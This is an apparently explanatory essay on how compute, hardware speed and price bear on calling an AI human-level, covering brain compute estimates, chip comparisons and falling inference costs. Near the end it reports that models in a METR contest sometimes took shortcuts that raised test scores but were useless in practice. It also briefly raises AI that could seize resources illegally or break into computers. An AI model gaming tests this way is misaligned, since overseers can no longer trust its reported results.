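Effort makes a large difference with the Standard harness, although low effort did worse than none, and it makes hardly any difference with the Provider Adapter. Astra's higher score with the Provider Adapter did not come from using more compute. On the games it solved with both harnesses, it used 49 per cent fewer tokens with the Provider Adapter and finished about 3.7 times as fast.

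The rise from 62.7 to 99.9 per cent therefore comes from a change of design, not of hardware or model, because a harness is part of the procedure that turns inputs into outputs. Two months earlier, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had reported a similar jump for another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, with the same two features turned on.

ARC-AGI-3 compares the number of actions a player takes with the number that people need, and the games don't advance until the player moves. A slow machine therefore doesn't lower a model's score, as long as the tester is willing to wait.

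### Gains that shrink, and tasks where they stop

In chess, Go and most of the language-model tests, each doubling of compute eventually improves performance less than the one before, partly because possibilities multiply with each step. A typical chess position has about 35 legal moves, according to Silver and colleagues, so a program that examined every continuation would need 35 times as much compute to search one move further ahead. Doubling its compute would let it search only about a fifth of a move further. Good programs do better than this by ignoring most continuations, but the compute they need still grows in the same way.

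Repeated attempts have a different limit. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt, its chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If p is one third, which matches Astra's record on two of the Erdős problems, three attempts give a 70 per cent chance of a solution, six give 91 per cent and twelve give 99 per cent. If p is zero, more attempts don't help. The formula also assumes that someone or something can tell the correct answer from the wrong ones. Lean can do this for proofs, but many tasks have no equivalent.

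*How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?* (2026) reviews controlled comparisons and finds two limits on the gains from drawing more samples from a model. The chance that at least one sample is correct keeps rising, but the accuracy of the final answer levels off if the model chooses it by majority vote. An unreliable checker also limits the gains. A smaller model with extra compute can match a larger one in mathematics, but only on questions that the smaller model already solves fairly often.

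Longer reasoning can even make answers worse. *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) tested two mid-sized open models on 60 mathematics competition problems, limiting their reasoning to between 500 and 16,000 tokens. At the 500-token limit, one model scored 28 per cent and the other 25 per cent. Accuracy peaked at 12,000 tokens and fell at higher limits. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) found similar declines on tasks designed to provoke them, but accuracy on standard arithmetic tests stayed high however long the models reasoned. Such declines may therefore be uncommon in ordinary use.

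But a flat curve doesn't always mean that a model has reached its limit. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) ran models from OpenAI and Anthropic on seven benchmarks and found that where improvement stopped depended on both the model and the task, and that no single way of using the compute worked best in every case. Tests with small compute budgets can miss abilities that appear only with larger ones, and the study suggests that they may miss more as models improve.

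### Why games may be a poor guide

Extra compute is unusually useful in chess and Go. The rules are exact, so a program can try out a line of play internally and abandon it without consequences, and the result is never in dispute. An engineer can't test thousands of bridges this way without an accurate simulator, and a manager can't take back a decision to see how another would have turned out. A faster computer also doesn't shorten the time a job requires waiting for other people's replies.

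Silver and colleagues were more optimistic about what could be learned from Go. They pointed out that the previous breakthrough in computer Go, searching by random simulation, had led to advances in planning and scheduling. But in planning and scheduling, as in Go, a program can generate options and score them, so these advances don't show that the gains extend to work without a clear score.

The evidence is less encouraging for AI agents, which use tools and take many steps to finish a task. *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?* cites a study in which a higher reasoning effort setting gave equal or lower accuracy in 21 of 36 combinations of model, agent software and benchmark. Agents' tasks resemble an employee's work more than chess does, so this result is a reason to doubt that faster hardware alone would raise general ability as steadily as it raises a chess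 program's Elo rating.

A system that does many kinds of work also has a different curve of performance against hardware speed for each kind, some steep and some nearly flat. Stockfish has only one skill, so slowing it down lowers one rating. A general system moved to a slower machine with the same deadlines could fall far below people at some tasks and still match them at others.

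## How much hardware would a human-level design need?

No one has yet built a system that everyone accepts as human-level, so researchers estimate its hardware needs from the only example, the brain. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, consulted more than 30 experts for the foundation Open Philanthropy. He asked how many FLOP/s a computer would need to do the brain's tasks, given the right software. He thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough, the speed the slow emulation needed to keep up with its original. He gave less than a 10 per cent chance that more than 10²¹ FLOP/s is needed.

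These figures cover only running a finished system. Carlsmith mentions an image classifier that needs about 10¹⁰ FLOP to label a picture but took a billion times as much to train.

### Counting signals between neurons

The brain has about 100 billion neurons, cells that send one another brief electrical pulses called spikes. A spike travels along a neuron's output fibre to junctions called synapses, where it makes the next neuron slightly more or less likely to fire. Each synapse has a strength, and learning changes these strengths. The commonest way to estimate the brain's processing is to count how often spikes reach synapses and allow some arithmetic for each arrival:

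FLOP/s = number of synapses × spikes per second at each synapse × FLOP per spike.

Most estimates Carlsmith found put the average neuron at 1,000 to 10,000 synapses, and the whole brain at 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵. He used a spike rate of 0.1 to 1 per second. The brain's energy supply is probably too small for the rate of about 100 per second that many earlier writers assumed. Lennie (2003), whom Carlsmith cites, calculated that an average of 1.8 spikes per second would use more energy than the whole brain normally consumes, and that 13 would use more than the whole body does.

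The amount of arithmetic needed for each spike is harder to estimate. In the simplest model, a spike adds the synapse's strength to the voltage of the receiving neuron, which takes one FLOP. But the effect of a real spike rises and fades over some milliseconds, and Sarpeshkar (2010) allowed 40 FLOP for this alone. Carlsmith set his upper figure at 100 FLOP to allow for mechanisms he might have missed.

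The low and high values in the table below are Carlsmith's. The middle values are roughly halfway between them on a logarithmic scale.

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synapses | 10¹⁴ | 3 × 10¹⁴ | 10¹⁵ |
| Spikes per second at each synapse | 0.1 | 0.3 | 1 |
| FLOP per spike | 1 | 10 | 100 |
| Total FLOP/s | 10¹³ | 9 × 10¹⁴ | 10¹⁷ |

A model of the brain must also compute when each neuron fires. A simple model of a neuron needs 5,000 to 13,000 FLOP/s, so 100 billion of them would need about 10¹⁵. The classic Hodgkin-Huxley model, which tracks the flow of ions through the cell's membrane, needs about a million FLOP/s per neuron, or 10¹⁷ in total. Both totals fall within Carlsmith's range. But some recent neural-network models of single cells need between 10⁷ and 10¹⁰ FLOP/s each. If every neuron needed the higher figure, the total would be 10²¹.

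Carlsmith also assumed that a synapse needs no computation except when a spike arrives. Some simulations instead update every synapse at every time step. With one-millisecond steps, that means 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ updates per second, and each update may take several FLOP.

The brain's energy use puts a rough upper limit on the computation a human-level design would need. Landauer's principle sets a minimum energy for erasing a bit of information. The brain runs on about 20 watts, and Sandberg (2016) calculated that this allows at most about 2 × 10²² irreversible operations per second. Carlsmith didn't consider the argument conclusive, but he thought the true requirement was unlikely to exceed limits of this kind.

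### Scaling up from the retina

The roboticist Hans Moravec avoided counting synapses altogether. He started with the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because its job is well understood and robot vision programs do something similar. The calculation in Moravec (1998), *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, has four steps:

1. The retina detects edges and movement at about a million points in an image, and it processes about ten images per second.
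2. A robot vision program needs about 100 computer instructions for each detection.
3. Matching the retina therefore takes 10⁶ × 10 × 100 = 10⁹ instructions per second.
4. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching the brain takes about 10¹⁴ instructions per second.

Moravec estimated the computing power needed by very efficient programs that reproduce what groups of about a thousand neurons do together, without simulating each neuron. His figure works out to only 1,000 instructions per second per neuron, which he thought was probably too few for such a simulation. In effect, his estimate is for a design that differs from the brain's but produces the same results.

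The estimate depends heavily on the last step, scaling up from the retina to the whole brain. Moravec scaled by volume. Scaling by neuron count would give 10¹² instructions per second, since by his own counts the brain has only 1,000 times as many neurons as the retina. An earlier version of the calculation, described in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, scaled by neuron count and arrived at 10¹³ operations per second.

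The starting point is also doubtful, because the retina may do more than detect edges and movement. About a million cells carry its output to the brain. Modelling each separately at 10⁷ FLOP/s, the bottom of the range for the recent neural-network models, would take 10¹³ FLOP/s, 10,000 times Moravec's figure for the whole retina. Carlsmith gave little weight to either kind of retinal estimate, partly because the rest of the brain may work differently.

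Sotala warns that there is no reliable way to convert instructions per second into FLOP/s. The rough rule he uses turns Moravec's estimate of 10¹⁴ instructions per second into 10¹¹ FLOP/s, a thousandth of the figure he would get by counting each instruction as one FLOP.

*Robot Predictions Evolution* recounts a forecast that a $10,000 computer would perform 10¹³ operations per second by about 2020 or 2030. By 2020, according to Carlsmith, an AI chip costing about $10,000 could perform about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. The hardware was on time and faster than forecast, but there was still no machine with human abilities. Either the estimate of the computing power needed was too low or the software was missing.

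### How much detail does an emulation need?

The cost of a whole brain emulation depends on how finely it must copy the brain's processes. Carlsmith reports the estimates of Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), who considered a series of levels:

| What the emulation represents | FLOP/s |
|---|---|
| Average activity of groups of neurons | 10¹⁵ |
| Individual neurons and their spikes | 10¹⁸ |
| Concentrations of chemicals inside cells | 10²⁵ |
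| States of protein complexes | 10²⁷ |
| Random behaviour of single molecules | 10⁴³ |

These estimates are very rough. Carlsmith notes that the method Sandberg and Bostrom used elsewhere would give 10¹⁹ in the second row. In an informal poll at a workshop on brain emulation, most people seemed to expect the necessary level to lie between the second and third rows. Those rows still differ by a factor of ten million, and people who attend such a workshop are not a neutral sample.

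Carlsmith argued for the lower hardware estimates. A process inside a neuron can affect what a person does only by changing the signals that the neuron sends to other cells, so a model that gets those signals right can leave out most of the chemistry. Some of the experts he consulted want evidence before adding detail to simple models that have had some success, while others start from the full biology and want evidence before leaving anything out.

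Hardware may have little to do with how well we can simulate a brain, as the roundworm *C. elegans* shows. It has 302 neurons, and biologists have had a map of their connections since 1986. As of 2020, nobody had built a simulation that behaved like the real worm in a wide range of situations, because researchers didn't know what to calculate. They had enough compute, since even at 10¹⁰ FLOP/s per neuron, the simulation would need only about 3 × 10¹² FLOP/s, which a single AI chip of the time could easily supply.

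### The brain compared with an AI chip

Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip that went on sale in 2022, is a convenient comparison because its speed is close to Carlsmith's central figure. Newer chips have more speed and memory, in broadly similar proportions. The table's last column shows 100,000 H100s together, and the largest data centres of 2026 are several times bigger.

| | Brain | One H100 | 100,000 H100s |
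|---|---|---|---|
| Speed (FLOP/s) | 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ | 10¹⁵ | 10²⁰ |
| Memory (terabytes) | 100 to 1,000 | 0.08 | 8,000 |
| Communication (TEPS) | 2 × 10¹³ to 6 × 10¹⁴ | about 2 × 10¹² | at most 2 × 10¹⁷ |
| Power | 20 watts | 700 watts | 70 megawatts for the chips alone |

The H100's greatest weakness is memory. If each synapse takes one byte, as Moravec assumed, storing the strengths of 10¹⁴ synapses takes 1,250 H100s, even though one may be fast enough to do the arithmetic. Moravec didn't expect this problem, because computers in 1998 typically had about one byte of memory for each instruction per second, and he estimated that the brain had about the same ratio. He noted that video processors were an exception, with far more speed relative to their memory. AI chips developed from graphics processors, and the H100 has one byte of memory for every 12,500 FLOP/s.

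Communication is harder to compare. One measure is traversed edges per second (TEPS), the rate at which a machine can follow connections in a network. Carlsmith cites an estimate of the brain's TEPS by AI Impacts, which also found that a small set of computers achieved about 1.7 billion TEPS for every 10¹² FLOP/s. If that ratio holds for the H100, as the table assumes, matching the brain's TEPS would take about 10 to 400 chips. The true number may be higher, because AI chips are built for large blocks of regular arithmetic, not for following scattered connections. The links between chips in a data centre would also slow communication.

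In 2005, Eugene Izhikevich ran into both limits when he simulated a network the size of a human brain. Storing the strengths of its synapses would have taken 10,000 terabytes, which he didn't have, so his program regenerated the connections at every time step. Simulating one second took 50 days. This shows how a lack of memory can slow a simulation down, although the network was not a copy of anyone's brain.

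How the hardware's power use compares with the brain's depends on which estimate of the brain's computation is right. If the brain does the equivalent of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, an H100 uses 35 times as much power to match it. If the figure is 10¹⁷, the chips use 3,500 times as much. But if 10¹³ is enough, one H100 could do the work with a hundredth of its capacity, or about 7 watts, and would be more efficient than the brain. Running 1,250 chips just for their memory would use 875 kilowatts, more than 40,000 times as much as the brain.

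Machines also have advantages over brains. A chip's components work far faster than neurons, and an owner can add more of them, whereas nobody can drastically upgrade a brain. Sotala calculates that a mind running 10 per cent faster than an otherwise equal rival would gain more than a month every year. Sotala also thinks that extra processors might make a mind more intelligent, since brain size correlates with intelligence among rats, among humans and across species. This correlation is at most suggestive, because a bigger brain may differ in other ways and more processors don't help a program that can't use them.

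Digital minds are also much cheaper to reproduce. A person takes two or three decades to start doing productive work, and Sotala puts the cost of raising a child to 18 in the United States at $216,000 to $252,000. The only cost of copying a finished digital mind is access to the hardware that runs the copy.

Sotala counts hardware as an advantage only when it exceeds the minimum a digital mind needs to match a brain's processing power and memory. A single H100 probably has too little memory to meet that minimum. The data centre exceeds it on every measure except energy, unless the brain needs much more compute than Carlsmith thought.

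### A million dollars an hour

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) make the strongest claim that hardware is inadequate, in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*. Allyn-Feuer directed AI products at the drug company GSK, and Sanders was a research engineer at OpenAI with a doctorate in applied physics. They considered AI that could do nearly all valuable human work for less than $25 an hour, including the cost of training and any robot bodies. They estimated that an AI that needed as much compute as the brain might cost about $1 million an hour to run on 2023 chips.

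The main reason is their estimate of the brain, which they put at 10²⁰ to 10²¹ FLOP/s. The price then follows from a short formula:

cost per hour = (FLOP/s needed ÷ FLOP/s per chip) × hourly price of a chip.

Suppose that a chip performs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s and rents for $2 an hour, a round figure close to what cloud companies have charged for an H100. Counting only speed, the different brain estimates give these costs:

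| Brain estimate | FLOP/s | Chips | Cost per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith, low | 10¹³ | 0.01 | $0.02 |
| Carlsmith, central | 10¹⁵ | 1 | $2 |
| Carlsmith, high | 10¹⁷ | 100 | $200 |
| Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, low | 10²⁰ | 100,000 | $200,000 |
| Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, high | 10²¹ | 1,000,000 | $2,000,000 |

The $1 million figure lies between the last two rows. Carlsmith's central figure gives $2 an hour with the same chips at the same price, so the disagreement is almost entirely about how much computation the brain does. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders knew of his report and thought he had underestimated the computation needed by many orders of magnitude. Memory requirements narrow the gap somewhat, because holding one mind would take 1,250 chips, at a rental cost of $2,500 an hour. Copies that use the same stored connection strengths could share that cost.

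Allyn-Feuer and Sanders gave an 80 per cent chance that the compute AGI needs would be within four orders of magnitude of their estimate for the brain. On 2023 hardware, that range would cost from $100 to $10 billion an hour.

They estimated a 16 per cent chance that the cost would fall below $25 an hour by 2043, assuming that the necessary algorithms and training methods existed. They put the total shortfall at about five orders of magnitude and expected better hardware to make up no more than about two, so the design would have to need about 1,000 times less compute than their figure for the brain. If their uncertainty follows a bell curve on a scale of powers of ten, a simple calculation puts the chance of that at about 17 per cent, close to their estimate.

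Systems running in 2026 cost far less than $1 million an hour. Epoch AI spent about $220,000 on all of GPT-6 Astra's attempts at the Erdős conjectures, which would pay for about 13 minutes at that rate.

A rough calculation for ordinary use gives a similar result. A language model performs about two FLOP per token for each parameter (a number adjusted in training) that it uses. A model that uses 100 billion parameters and writes 100 tokens per second therefore needs about 2 × 10¹³ FLOP/s, a fiftieth of Carlsmith's central figure. If the company that owns it charges $30 per million tokens, an hour of continuous writing costs about $11, plus the charge for the text the model reads. The price may not cover the company's full costs, but even a cost a hundred times higher would be about $1,100 an hour.

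Allyn-Feuer and Sanders were discussing AI that could do nearly all human work, including physical jobs, so these prices don't refute them outright. They explicitly excluded language models that are merely as good as people at reading and writing. No system in 2026 meets their standard, so we don't know what one would cost. But the prices do show that a machine can do some very difficult intellectual work with far less than 10²⁰ FLOP/s. If a complete human-level system would still cost $1 million an hour, nearly all of that cost must come from abilities that current systems lack. Those might include driving, walking and learning on the job, but it is not obvious why they should need millions of times more compute than proving theorems.

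### Can the brain tell us how much compute is necessary?

An estimate of the brain's compute can show at most that some amount is enough for a human-level system. Carlsmith compares the problem to building a bridge when only one such bridge exists. Counting its bricks shows how many are enough, but not how few a better engineer could use. The engineer could copy the old bridge, but AI developers don't know how to copy the brain, so the estimate can't establish how much compute the first human-level system will need.

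A human-level machine might need much less compute than the brain. Sotala cites a production-planning problem that computers solved 43 million times faster in 2003 than in 1988. Better hardware accounted for a factor of about 1,000 and better algorithms for about 43,000. But planning problems have an exact mathematical form, and there may be less room to improve on methods that evolution has refined for a very long time.

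Paul Christiano, who advised Carlsmith, expected that for at least some tasks, the brain uses most of its resources and its methods are close to the most efficient possible. If he is right, the compute needed depends on what "human-level" means. Matching people at everything would include matching them at those tasks, so a machine would need roughly as much compute as the brain. It may need far less if it only has to do a particular job. Stockfish, for example, can beat any human chess player on a home computer.

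A machine might also need more computing power than the brain. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expect early versions of AGI to be crude, and they note that chips built to multiply matrices impose further constraints. Carlsmith adds that developers can use only the designs that their training methods can find, so a very efficient program could exist without anyone ever discovering it.

Researchers who expect AGI to use learning methods like the brain's disagree about how much hardware it would take, even though they seem to have the best reason to trust estimates based on the brain. Optimists argue that 10¹⁴ synapses, each receiving one spike per second, need only 10¹⁴ simple operations per second, which a single AI chip can supply. Sceptics reply that understanding the physical world takes a vast number of synapses, many of them linking distant parts of the network, and that one or two chips can't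 store or connect them all.

The answer depends mainly on how much of what the brain stores a machine would also have to store. Moravec pointed out that the human genome contains only a few billion bits, far too few to specify the connections of 100 billion neurons. A brain's initial design would therefore fit easily in the memory of one H100, and most of the detail in its synapses must come from growth and learning. If a machine could store what a person learns much more compactly, one chip might have enough memory as well as enough speed. If it needed a byte for each of 10¹⁴ synapses, storing the mind would take 1,250 chips, but running it would use less than a thousandth of their combined speed.

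## Is an AI human-level if it costs more than a person?

An AI that matches what people can do, but costs more than a person, is human-level at any cost but not at human cost. The first standard ignores speed and expense, while the second requires the AI to match people at a person's price and speed or better. Grace thought that developers could plausibly meet the first standard years before the second, and that the earlier milestone would matter much less to the economy.

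### Which questions depend on price?

AI Impacts says the two meanings matter for different questions. Human level at any cost matters for how people will react to such an AI and whether it might acquire resources illegally and cause destruction. Human level at human cost matters for whether AI replaces workers, makes the economy grow very fast or speeds up legitimate AI research.

An employer can hire a person instead of using the AI, so the choice usually depends on price. But someone planning an attack may need the AI to succeed only once. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimate that running one AI on 2023 chips would cost $1 million an hour, which is $168 million a week. No firm would pay that for an engineer, but a government might pay it for a weapon. An AI that broke into other people's computers would not pay for its hardware.

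Price still limits some dangers. A group that can barely afford to run one copy can't run a million, so threats that depend on large numbers of copies can't arise until the cost falls.

### How slow hardware becomes a price

If one computer is too slow, its owner can often make up the speed by paying to rent more. The slow emulation takes 8,000 hours to do an eight-hour job. If its work could be divided perfectly among 1,000 computers, they would finish in eight hours. The owner would still pay for 8,000 computer-hours, so the extra speed would add nothing to the cost.

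If only 99 per cent of the work can run in parallel, as before, and each computer rents for 10 cents an hour, Amdahl's law gives these results:

| Computers | Hours to finish | Total rent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8,000 | $800 |
| 10 | 872 | $872 |
| 100 | 159 | $1,592 |
| 1,000 | 88 | $8,792 |
| 10,000 | 81 | $80,792 |

A test of human cost needs a time limit as well as a price. An engineer at $120 an hour costs $960 for an eight-hour day. One computer can do the same work for less, but it takes 333 days. A thousand computers cost nine times as much as the engineer and still take 88 hours. The sequential part of the work takes 80 hours, and only a computer with faster components or a different design could reduce that.

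AI Impacts warned that an early human-level AI might be both more expensive and much slower than a person, which would make it hard to predict when it could replace anyone. Speed has so far been the smaller problem. METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents, says in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that agents are typically several times faster than people, though this varies with the model and the task.

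### How long would the price take to fall?

Suppose an AI costs R times as much as a person for the same work, and its price falls by a factor of d each year. After t years the ratio is R ÷ dᵗ. The AI costs the same as the person when dᵗ = R, so

years = log(R) ÷ log(d).

Even a very large gap between the price of an AI and that of a person can close quickly if AI prices keep falling fast. An AI that costs 1,000 times as much as a person would reach a person's price in about 4.3 years if its price fell 5-fold a year, 3 years at 10-fold, and 1.8 years at 50-fold. At the 10-fold rate, an AI that costs 10,000 times as much as a person would take only one year longer.

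The formula assumes that the price falls at a steady rate, that the person's pay stays the same and that the rate applies to the work in question. Pay changes too slowly to matter much here, but the other two assumptions need checking.

### Have prices fallen steadily?

AI companies usually charge by the token, so token prices are the easiest costs to track. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that the price per token for a given level of performance fell more than 10-fold between April 2023 and March 2025. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) cites Epoch AI's study as finding falls of between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the level of performance.

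A model with cheaper tokens can still cost more to run if it uses more of them. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) therefore calculates the cost of running whole benchmarks between April 2024 and November 2025, focusing on the models that gave the best performance for their price at the time. The cost of reaching a given score fell about 5.3-fold a year on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice test of advanced science, and about 11.7-fold a year on competition mathematics.

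Of the three benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified, where models fix bugs in real software, most resembles a job. The estimated fall in price there was 4.7-fold, but with only 13 data points, the 90 per cent confidence interval ran from a rise in price to a 32-fold fall.

In September 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score was falling 13-fold a year. Its report, by Luke Emberson and David Roodman, tracks the cheapest model that could reach each score and accounts for the number of tokens used. Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias*, a Portuguese article on the report, gives an example from the GPQA Diamond benchmark. A model that OpenAI released in January 2025 answered 81 per cent of the questions correctly at $0.30 a question. Less than 18 months later, another OpenAI model matched that score for $0.0004 a question, a 725-fold fall.

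Across the five benchmarks in the report, the cost of a new level of performance fell by an average of 66 per cent a quarter (about 75-fold a year) when a model first reached it, but by only 32 per cent a quarter (about 4.7-fold a year) two years later. Emberson and Roodman suggest, without testing the idea, that the first company to offer a new ability can charge extra until competitors catch up.

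This slowdown matters more for large gaps than for small ones. Suppose the rate declines evenly over the first two years and then stays constant. A 1,000-fold gap would close in about 2.7 years, the same as with a steady 13-fold annual fall. A million-fold gap would take about 7.2 years instead of 5.4.

Zhu found a much slower decline. From January 2025 to July 2026, the price per token, adjusted for quality, fell by about 40 per cent a year, or 1.67-fold (95 per cent interval: 10 to 59 per cent). Half of the fall came in two months of 2025, as cheap new models came on sale, and the price did not fall from January to July 2026.

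Part of the difference is that Zhu averaged over all the models on sale, while Epoch AI followed the cheapest one that was good enough. But Zhu also tracked the cheapest capable models, and their price per token fell by only 37 to 57 per cent a year, depending on how capable they had to be. Zhu's estimates of the price per completed task were consistent with either a rise or a fall, and Zhu withdrew a per-task result that had appeared in an earlier version of the paper. Those estimates relied on token counts from a single point in 2026 and covered only 14 of the 87 models on Epoch AI's list of the cheapest, so they don't contradict the 13-fold figure either.

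The table shows how long a 1,000-fold gap would take to close at each rate.

| What became cheaper | Yearly fall | Years to close the gap |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips, for the same speed (Epoch AI) | 1.49-fold | 17 |
| Tokens, adjusted for quality (Zhu) | 1.67-fold | 14 |
| A given score at fixing software (Gundlach and colleagues) | 4.7-fold | 4.5 |
| A given score in science (Gundlach and colleagues) | 5.3-fold | 4.1 |
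| A given score in mathematics (Gundlach and colleagues) | 11.7-fold | 2.8 |
| A given score, average of five tests (Epoch AI) | 13-fold | 2.7 |

Epoch AI found that a dollar spent on AI chips has bought about 49 per cent more performance each year since 2023. Cheaper hardware therefore explains only a small part of the fall in the cost of reaching a given score. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that better algorithms alone cut that cost by a factor of about three each year, and they attribute some of the rest of the fall to competition between sellers.

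An emulation might not benefit from most of this. If nobody could find a more efficient version of its design, its cost would fall only as fast as hardware costs. A 1,000-fold gap would then take about 17 years to close, instead of three or four.

### Why cheaper tokens can mean more expensive work

The cost of using a model on a task is roughly

cost per task = tokens used × price per token.

Gundlach and colleagues give an example in which the price of running a model falls 10-fold, but a small improvement in its score takes 100 times as much computation. The improved result then costs 10 times as much as the old one. They found a similar pattern in practice. The cost of running the best available model on their three benchmarks rose between 3-fold and 18-fold a year, while the cost of matching any earlier score fell.

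Agents make the number of tokens even harder to predict. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) explains that an agent repeatedly feeds the same accumulated text into the model, so the user pays for that text many times. The study found that token use varied widely between problems and between runs, and runs that used more tokens were not more successful.

Cost also depends on the model. *Same Context, Different Agents* (2026) compared agents on a set of data tasks at October 2026 list prices. A basic run cost $8.46 per task with GPT-6 Astra and about 5.5 cents with GLM, a roughly 150-fold difference. Coordinating several agents on a task multiplied the cost by 1.7 to 4, depending on the group of models. These figures don't hold the quality of the work constant, so they don't show which model is better value.

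### How AI costs compare with human pay

People can solve the ARC-AGI puzzles without special training, so they are a useful first comparison. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's o3 cost about $4,500 per puzzle on ARC-AGI-1. A year later, GPT-5.2 Pro solved 90.5 per cent of the puzzles at about $12 each, a 390-fold fall in cost. At that rate, a 1,000-fold cost gap would close in 14 months. But Vahdati and colleagues attribute most of the saving to running fewer attempts in parallel. Developers can't keep cutting costs this way, because a model has to make at least one attempt.

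By February 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was solving 93 per cent of the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles for $1.88 each. On the harder ARC-AGI-2, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think solved 84.6 per cent for $13.62 each. Vahdati and colleagues estimated that even the most efficient of the leading models cost 20 to 40 times as much as human effort.

Such a ratio depends on the hourly rate assumed for the person. If someone spends three minutes on a puzzle, their time costs 75 cents at $15 an hour, and Opus 4.6 is 2.5 times as expensive. At $120 an hour, their time costs $6, and Opus 4.6 costs less than a third as much.

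The cost of AI software work can be compared more directly with human pay. METR measures an agent's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the agent completes on half its attempts. Ord's *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* used a METR chart of costs to work out hourly rates in December 2025. He divided the cost of a task by the hours a person would need, so if running an agent on a two-hour task costs $20, its rate is $10 an hour, however quickly it finishes.

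By this measure, a human software engineer cost at least $120 an hour. At the task lengths where the agents were cheapest, their costs ranged from 40 cents an hour for Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 to $40 an hour for o3. Longer tasks cost much more per hour. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks but $120 an hour on two-hour tasks, and o3 cost $350 an hour at its full horizon of an hour and a half. Ord warns that METR's prices for the OpenAI models were estimates and may have been several times too high.

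METR later found a similar pattern in AI research. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become* describes METR's "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an AI and a person achieve the same improvement. The AI is cheaper below that budget, and the person is cheaper above it. The test was a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. METR estimated that people needed about 16 hours of work for each 1 per cent gain in speed, or about $2,500 at $150 an hour. It considers this figure very uncertain.

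Each AI model could spend up to $10,000 per run, and the models' expenditure horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300. The best two, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, improved the speed by about 1 and 1.5 per cent. METR did not test newer models, which may do better.

These results suggest that R varies with the length of the task, even for a single model. An agent can be much cheaper than an engineer for an hour's work and more expensive for a day's. Anyone using the gap formula therefore has to choose a task length first.

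Ord concluded that the hourly cost of the best performance was probably rising, and that practical uses would fall further behind what AI could do in principle. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* replies that these costs can be significant at first but need not last, because the price of reaching a given capability falls quickly. The two claims are compatible. Suppose each new ability starts out ten times as expensive, relative to a person, as the one before it, and prices fall tenfold each year. Every ability would eventually become affordable, but each would take a year longer than the last, so the gap between AI first reaching human level and doing so at human cost would keep growing.

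### The cost of checking and correcting

The hourly rates above leave out the cost of finding and fixing mistakes. Suppose each attempt costs a, checking it costs c, and the AI succeeds with probability p. If its owner repeats the task until an attempt passes, the expected cost of one good result is

(a + c) ÷ p,

provided that the attempts are independent and the check is always right.

On a two-hour task at $120 an hour, GPT-5 costs $240, the same as the engineer. If half its attempts fail, each success costs $480 before checking. If an engineer spends half an hour checking each attempt, the cost rises to $600, or 2.5 times the engineer's charge for the task. Even if GPT-5 were free, checking would cost $120 per success, or $240 if each check took an hour, which would leave no saving over hiring the engineer.

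Checking also changes the gap formula, because an engineer's time doesn't get cheaper along with the AI's. Let k be the cost of human checking and correction per good result, as a share of what the person would charge to do the whole task. The AI breaks even when R ÷ dᵗ + k = 1, so

years = log(R ÷ (1 − k)) ÷ log(d).

If an AI starts out 1,000 times as expensive as a person and its price falls 10-fold each year, it takes 3 years to match the person's cost without checking, 3.3 years if k is one half, and 4 years if k is nine tenths. If k is 1 or more, the AI never becomes cheaper than the person, however far its price falls, unless it becomes more reliable or its work becomes quicker to check.

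Failed attempts add to the cost of long tasks. *Agent economics a BOTEC on feasibility*, a forum post, uses another analysis by Ord in which an agent's success rate falls exponentially with the length of the task. If an agent completes half of one-hour tasks, it completes about 25 per cent of two-hour tasks and about 6 per cent of four-hour tasks. Completing a four-hour task would take 16 attempts on average, and someone would have to check each one.

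METR's contest shows that the models' work has to be checked. According to The Decoder, the apparent gains from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 turned out to be random noise, and the models sometimes took shortcuts that improved test results but would have been useless in practice. Checking is easier in mathematics. When Lean checks a proof of an Erdős conjecture, the check costs almost nothing, so running the model accounts for nearly the full cost.

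### Should the definition include a price?

Without a price limit, a system can count as human-level because its owner paid for an enormous number of attempts. Vahdati and colleagues explain that the ARC-AGI benchmark treats cost as part of capability because people solve its puzzles with few resources. Spending can also make progress look faster than it is. Gundlach and colleagues found that about half of the measured progress on GPQA Diamond was associated with higher spending on running the models. Forecasts about jobs need to account for price, since a machine that costs 1,000 times as much as a worker would replace almost nobody.

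The main objection is that a price is not a property of the AI. If a company halved its prices to win customers, the same model on the same chips could become human-level. Zhu tracked list prices, which may differ from what buyers pay after discounts and from what the service costs to provide. Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless* also notes that prices can fall without production costs falling. Human pay varies too, so the same AI could be human-level in a high-wage country but not in a low-wage one.

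A price limit would also exclude systems that are already dangerous. A government that waited for AI to become as cheap as an employee before preparing for attacks could be years late.

Stating the cost ratio alongside a claim of "human-level" AI makes more sense than building one price into the definition. In the checking example, GPT-5 matches an engineer on two-hour tasks at 2.5 times the engineer's price. An employer can conclude from this that it shouldn't switch yet, and a security agency that the ability already exists.

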